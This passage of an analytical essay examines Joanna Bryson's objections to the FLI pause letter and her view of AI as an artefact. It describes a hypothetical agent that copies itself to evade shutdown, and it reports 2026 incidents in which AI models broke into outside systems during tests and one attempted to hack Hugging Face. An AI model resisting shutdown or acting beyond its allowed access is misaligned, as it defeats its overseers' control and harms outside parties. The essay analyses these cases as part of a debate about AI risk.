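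Tegmark gave this account six months later, when no laboratory had paused, and he had an interest in describing the letter as a success. But his account matches what FLI was asking governments for in April 2023. Tegmark himself made an accusation much like Bryson's, telling Albergotti that technology lobbyists exaggerate the rivalry with China to derail regulation.

The other signatories had their own reasons for signing. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories that spring, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but wanted to support a public statement that AI was too important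 to leave to the free market.

Several signatories had signed to get regulators to act. Alan Winfield, who co-wrote the Principles of Robotics with Bryson, told the students: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Alessandro Saffiotti, who heads a robotics laboratory in Sweden, hoped to alert politicians as well as the public. The people who replied may not be typical, since about three quarters of those contacted did not contribute. Still, their answers make it hard to believe that the signatories as a group were trying to keep regulators away from AI.

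The interviews also give Bryson's side some support. Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were worried mainly about present or near-term problems, including misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Winfield, who signed the letter, was angry about the low pay of outsourced content moderators and the lack of psychological support for them, but the letter does not mention these workers.

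## Bryson's doubts about the danger the letter described

The diversion claim is much weaker if the danger FLI described is real. If people might lose control of advanced AI, officials who spend time on that risk are doing part of their job, even if that leaves less time for biased hiring software. A critic could still argue that they divide their time badly, but would first have to compare the two dangers.

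FLI described a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds". Bryson regards AI as an artefact and an extension of the companies that supply it, and does not think these companies are building minds in this sense.

### The artefact argument

Under Bryson's definitions, an AI system can be an agent without being responsible for anything. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a keynote at a conference on autonomous agents, Bryson (2026) counts anything that causes change as an agent, including a chemical. She defines a moral agent as something that a society holds responsible for its actions. People assign this responsibility to each other, as peers, to keep their society going.

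Bryson thinks a machine has interests only if its designers give it some. Her example in the *Weizenbaum Journal* article is a machine that nobody could replace if it were destroyed, but only because its makers left out a backup for its memory. She therefore opposes laws that recognise the interests of AI, a position she and two co-authors had argued for in 2017.

Punishment does not work on machines either. Bryson told the Carnegie Council that the law holds people to account through things they badly want to avoid, such as isolation or losing money. Solitary confinement counts as torture even when the prisoner sees someone for an hour a day, and other social animals, such as guppies, dogs and sheep, will do almost anything to stay with their group. Engineers can get a robot to produce the sentence "I don't like to be alone", but Bryson does not think they can make isolation matter to a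 robot as it does to a social animal. A fine or prison sentence would therefore not change what the machine does, so the law has to target the people and companies that make or use it.

This is a good argument about who should answer for harm, but it leaves open how much harm a machine can do. A boiler can explode even though it has no interests and does not fear prison. The point about punishment also gives FLI some support. The threat of prison deters many people from crime, but it would not restrain a machine, so the machine's makers have to get its behaviour right beforehand.

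### The remarks to AFP in July 2023

Bryson's most direct known statement on existential risk from 2023 came in an article by the French news agency AFP. Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on Artificial Intelligence in international media* (2023), dated 6 July, reports that she said people might exploit AI to spread diseases more quickly. She considered AI a powerful weapon that authorities should monitor and regulate, but not an existential threat. This is the school's summary, so it may be blunter than what she said.

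A weapon needs someone to use it, which fits the artefact argument. Bryson had made the same point in 2018 in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report she wrote with 25 others on how criminals and governments might misuse the technology. She recalls on her website that her main contribution, besides attending the meeting, was insisting on the words "use of" in the title.

However, calling AI a weapon does not make the danger small. If somebody used AI to design and spread a disease, the number of deaths would not depend on whether the AI had a mind. Bryson's remark is more convincing as an argument that AI won't turn on humanity by itself than as an argument that it couldn't contribute to a catastrophe. If AI is a powerful weapon that needs monitoring, FLI's request that governments track highly capable systems looks fairly reasonable.

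Bryson had long believed that people can keep AI under control, while FLI was much less confident of this. In a 2019 chapter, Bryson and Theodorou called the legal and technical problems of control "fairly well understood and amenable to engineering". They thought it would be harder to find the political will to hold people accountable. While still at the University of Bath, Bryson objected to talk of AI taking over in *Artificial intelligence: can scientists stop negative outcomes*. She thought it wrong to regard AI as alien, because it makes humans smarter. She also said that engineers can build safe systems but sometimes make mistakes, and that nobody can guarantee they won't.

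### The 80th percentile

In September 2023 Bryson gave another reason for doubting that language models would become much more capable than people. She told the Carnegie Council that generative AI performs better than about 80% of people. She called this amazing, because it could raise many people's work to that level. But she thought generative AI would not reach even the peak of normal human production, because it is "an averaging of all of these people". She criticised experts who expected a model to know more than the internet contains, and said mining existing language would not lead to many new discoveries.

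If this limit held, FLI's fear of machines that outwit humanity would be far less plausible. A system that cannot match the best human experts might still do damage, but people could probably understand what it was doing and stop it.

The limit has not held in mathematics. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!", calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that any two corners of a many-sided shape in high dimensions are joined by a fairly short path along its edges, one whose length grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The AI disproved the conjecture, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted the result. The other solution was an efficient method for linear programming,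 which finds the best choice under a set of linear limits. The number of arithmetic steps the method needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

Averaging what people had already written could not have produced these results, because no human had solved either problem. Bryson overlooks what happens when a developer combines a model with a reliable way of checking its answers. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or more than 99 per cent, and a proof checker can identify a correct proof. Developers can also train the model further on its successful attempts, so that it improves beyond the text it first learned from.

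In her 2026 keynote slides, Bryson still describes generative AI as retrieving the most likely outcome for a given context. She mentions reinforcement learning (training by reward) only as a way of adding "guardrails" that suppress bad output. She leaves out its use in training models to solve problems.

Bryson (2025) had already put the claim more cautiously before the 2026 results, writing in *Generative AI use and human agency* that generative AI produces above-average output but "typically not top human output". The word "typically" allows for exceptions, and the claim may still be true of work that no program can check, such as a legal judgment. She is also right that the models depend on human culture. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined, and a committee of outside experts later accepted the proof. But Douglas,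 Gross and colleagues (November 2026), in "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory", said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

These results greatly weaken Bryson's argument from limited ability, but they don't show that a model would act against its builders' wishes, since people had asked for the proofs.

### Goals without a mind

Bryson answers this point most fully in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2025), where she, Katie Evans and Scott Robbins argue that a machine may have considerable independence in how it pursues a goal, but that at least one human always chooses the goal. That human's interests may differ from those of the person using the machine. A shopping assistant, for example, may serve the retailer better than the customer.

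Safety researchers can accept nearly all of this and still worry about how an AI system pursues its goals. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, told a World Economic Forum podcast that the concern doesn't require AI systems to be conscious, only to have goals. People normally set these goals, but a system may create sub-goals to reach them, and nobody can check every step an autonomous agent takes.

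Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website online at all times and gives it control of the servers. An engineer then tries to shut down the server the agent runs on. Even without any fear of death, the agent could copy itself to another server first, because it can't keep the website online once it stops running. A human chose the goal, but the agent would be acting against what the company wanted because the instruction left something out. If the agent were more capable, the engineer would find it harder to notice or remove the copy.

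The textbook chapter *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* describes a more extreme thought experiment of this kind, in which a seemingly harmless system threatens humanity because its designers specified its goals badly. It calls the scenario "seemingly absurd" and identifies a more immediate threat in self-driving cars and autonomous weapons that make life-or-death decisions without proper human oversight.

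In her 2026 slides, Bryson responds to the best-known version of the argument, the intelligence explosion, which she traces to I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. In this scenario, a machine learns to improve its own intelligence, each improvement speeds up the next, and the machine causes unintended harm while pursuing the priorities its designers gave it. Bryson replies that the explosion has already happened and that "AI-enhanced humans" are the result. She argues that if intelligence consists of parts such as perception, memory and action, then every machine is a form of AI, especially writing, and humans have had AI for 12,000 years. They have used it to turn fossil fuels and other living things into a greater total biomass with fewer species.

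Bryson's reply is clever, but she concedes a good deal to FLI by accepting that growing intelligence can have disastrous effects that nobody planned. She attributes those effects to humans with tools. For most of history this was obviously correct, because no tool could carry out a long task without a person. But we can learn little from the history of writing about software that can carry out such tasks on its own.

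### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

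Safety researchers can read this as a small example of what Bengio described. Anthropic set the task, and the models chose the steps, including some that Anthropic did not want. The models continued despite having evidence that something was wrong.

In Bryson's view, people at Anthropic made the important decisions when they designed the test, gave the models false information about it and failed to disconnect it from the internet. In a properly isolated test, the same recklessness would have harmed nobody outside. Bryson had argued in her 2025 post that AI is never an actor deserving credit or blame, although the companies that produce or deploy it, or at least the people in them, may be held to account.

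Researchers were similarly divided in a discussion of "rogue AI" that AIhub (2026) published in November. An OpenAI model's attempt to hack the AI company Hugging Face had prompted the discussion. Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen compared the developers to someone who takes an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and, when it bites a child, blames the dog for being wild. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University accepted the word "rogue" in some sense. He pointed out that old computer viruses still run on machines that nobody has retired, and thought that AI systems could build programs that persist in the same way. Developers can cut off an agent that depends on a large language model, but they must first identify it, and agents do not yet carry secure identities.

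Dietterich also blamed OpenAI for poor monitoring, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two explanations. A developer can be at fault even when its model behaves in a way it did not want. The incidents are evidence against any claim that an artefact does only what its makers wish. But they were far less serious than the loss of control over civilisation that FLI feared, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company was unable to stop its models.

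They also show a practical weakness in relying on accountability. Slavkovik said many academics were asking why nobody had been punished. If companies face no penalty for what their models do, they have less reason to prevent harm. Even a well-enforced penalty comes too late if the harm cannot be undone, so for the worst risks Bryson's approach depends on the checks a company must make before release.

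### Bryson's position since 2024

Bryson has not changed her basic view, but she has written more about control. *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (Bryson, 2026) began as a talk in May 2025 at a meeting on how the United States and Europe could cooperate in supervising AI. She wanted to help NATO members and partners understand that people can maintain control, particularly in military settings, and to compare the strengths of American and European methods. According to Hertie School (2026), the chapter discusses recent apparent failures of control and concludes that humans must create and safeguard the rules.

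Bryson and Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student, also worked out conditions for using AI in public administration. They argue that a government should keep clear and just lines of human accountability, and that staff whose work AI supports must be able to verify that the AI works correctly. They would introduce AI only where it does not make the bureaucracy less legitimate or less able to look after the public interest.

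The condition about verification is the most relevant to the dispute with FLI. On her website, Bryson calls it a myth that AI is necessarily opaque, because developers can make transparency a design requirement. They can record how they built and tested a system, but they still cannot fully explain how a large model arrives at its output. Even a complete record may therefore not let them predict how the model will behave in a new situation.

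By 2026 Bryson was alarmed about AI agents, though mostly about the people who trust them. In the abstract of her keynote, she describes experienced builders of such systems watching in horror as ordinary users hand over passwords and credit cards to "systems no one has validated". In her slides, she nevertheless describes a chatbot with two billion users as "by no means autonomous", because it consists of a model derived from human culture, guardrails designed by a company and a little memory about each user.

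She also worries about who controls the technology. In Gulan's interview *Your Strength Is Your Aggregate GDP × Your Motivation to Stay Unified*, she said that it "isn't useful to think of AI as any kind of actor", but that everyone should be terrified that a government might be able to switch off their devices remotely. Her latest known statement is the abstract of a talk on 25 September 2026, Max Planck Law's *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*. In it, she similarly argues that AI systems express capital and existing human culture, "not personality", and that careless use has created dependencies that transfer power.

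The Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to the subject in October 2025 with a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories wanted to prohibit its development until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 65,000 people had signed when FLI published its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. In The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Stuart Russell described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

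Bryson is not known to have commented on the 2025 statement, and her slides from the following May discuss superintelligence without mentioning the statement. She might accept part of the request as Russell reads it, since product law already expects manufacturers to take care before they sell something. But she probably would not want that duty to depend on whether a product counts as superintelligent.
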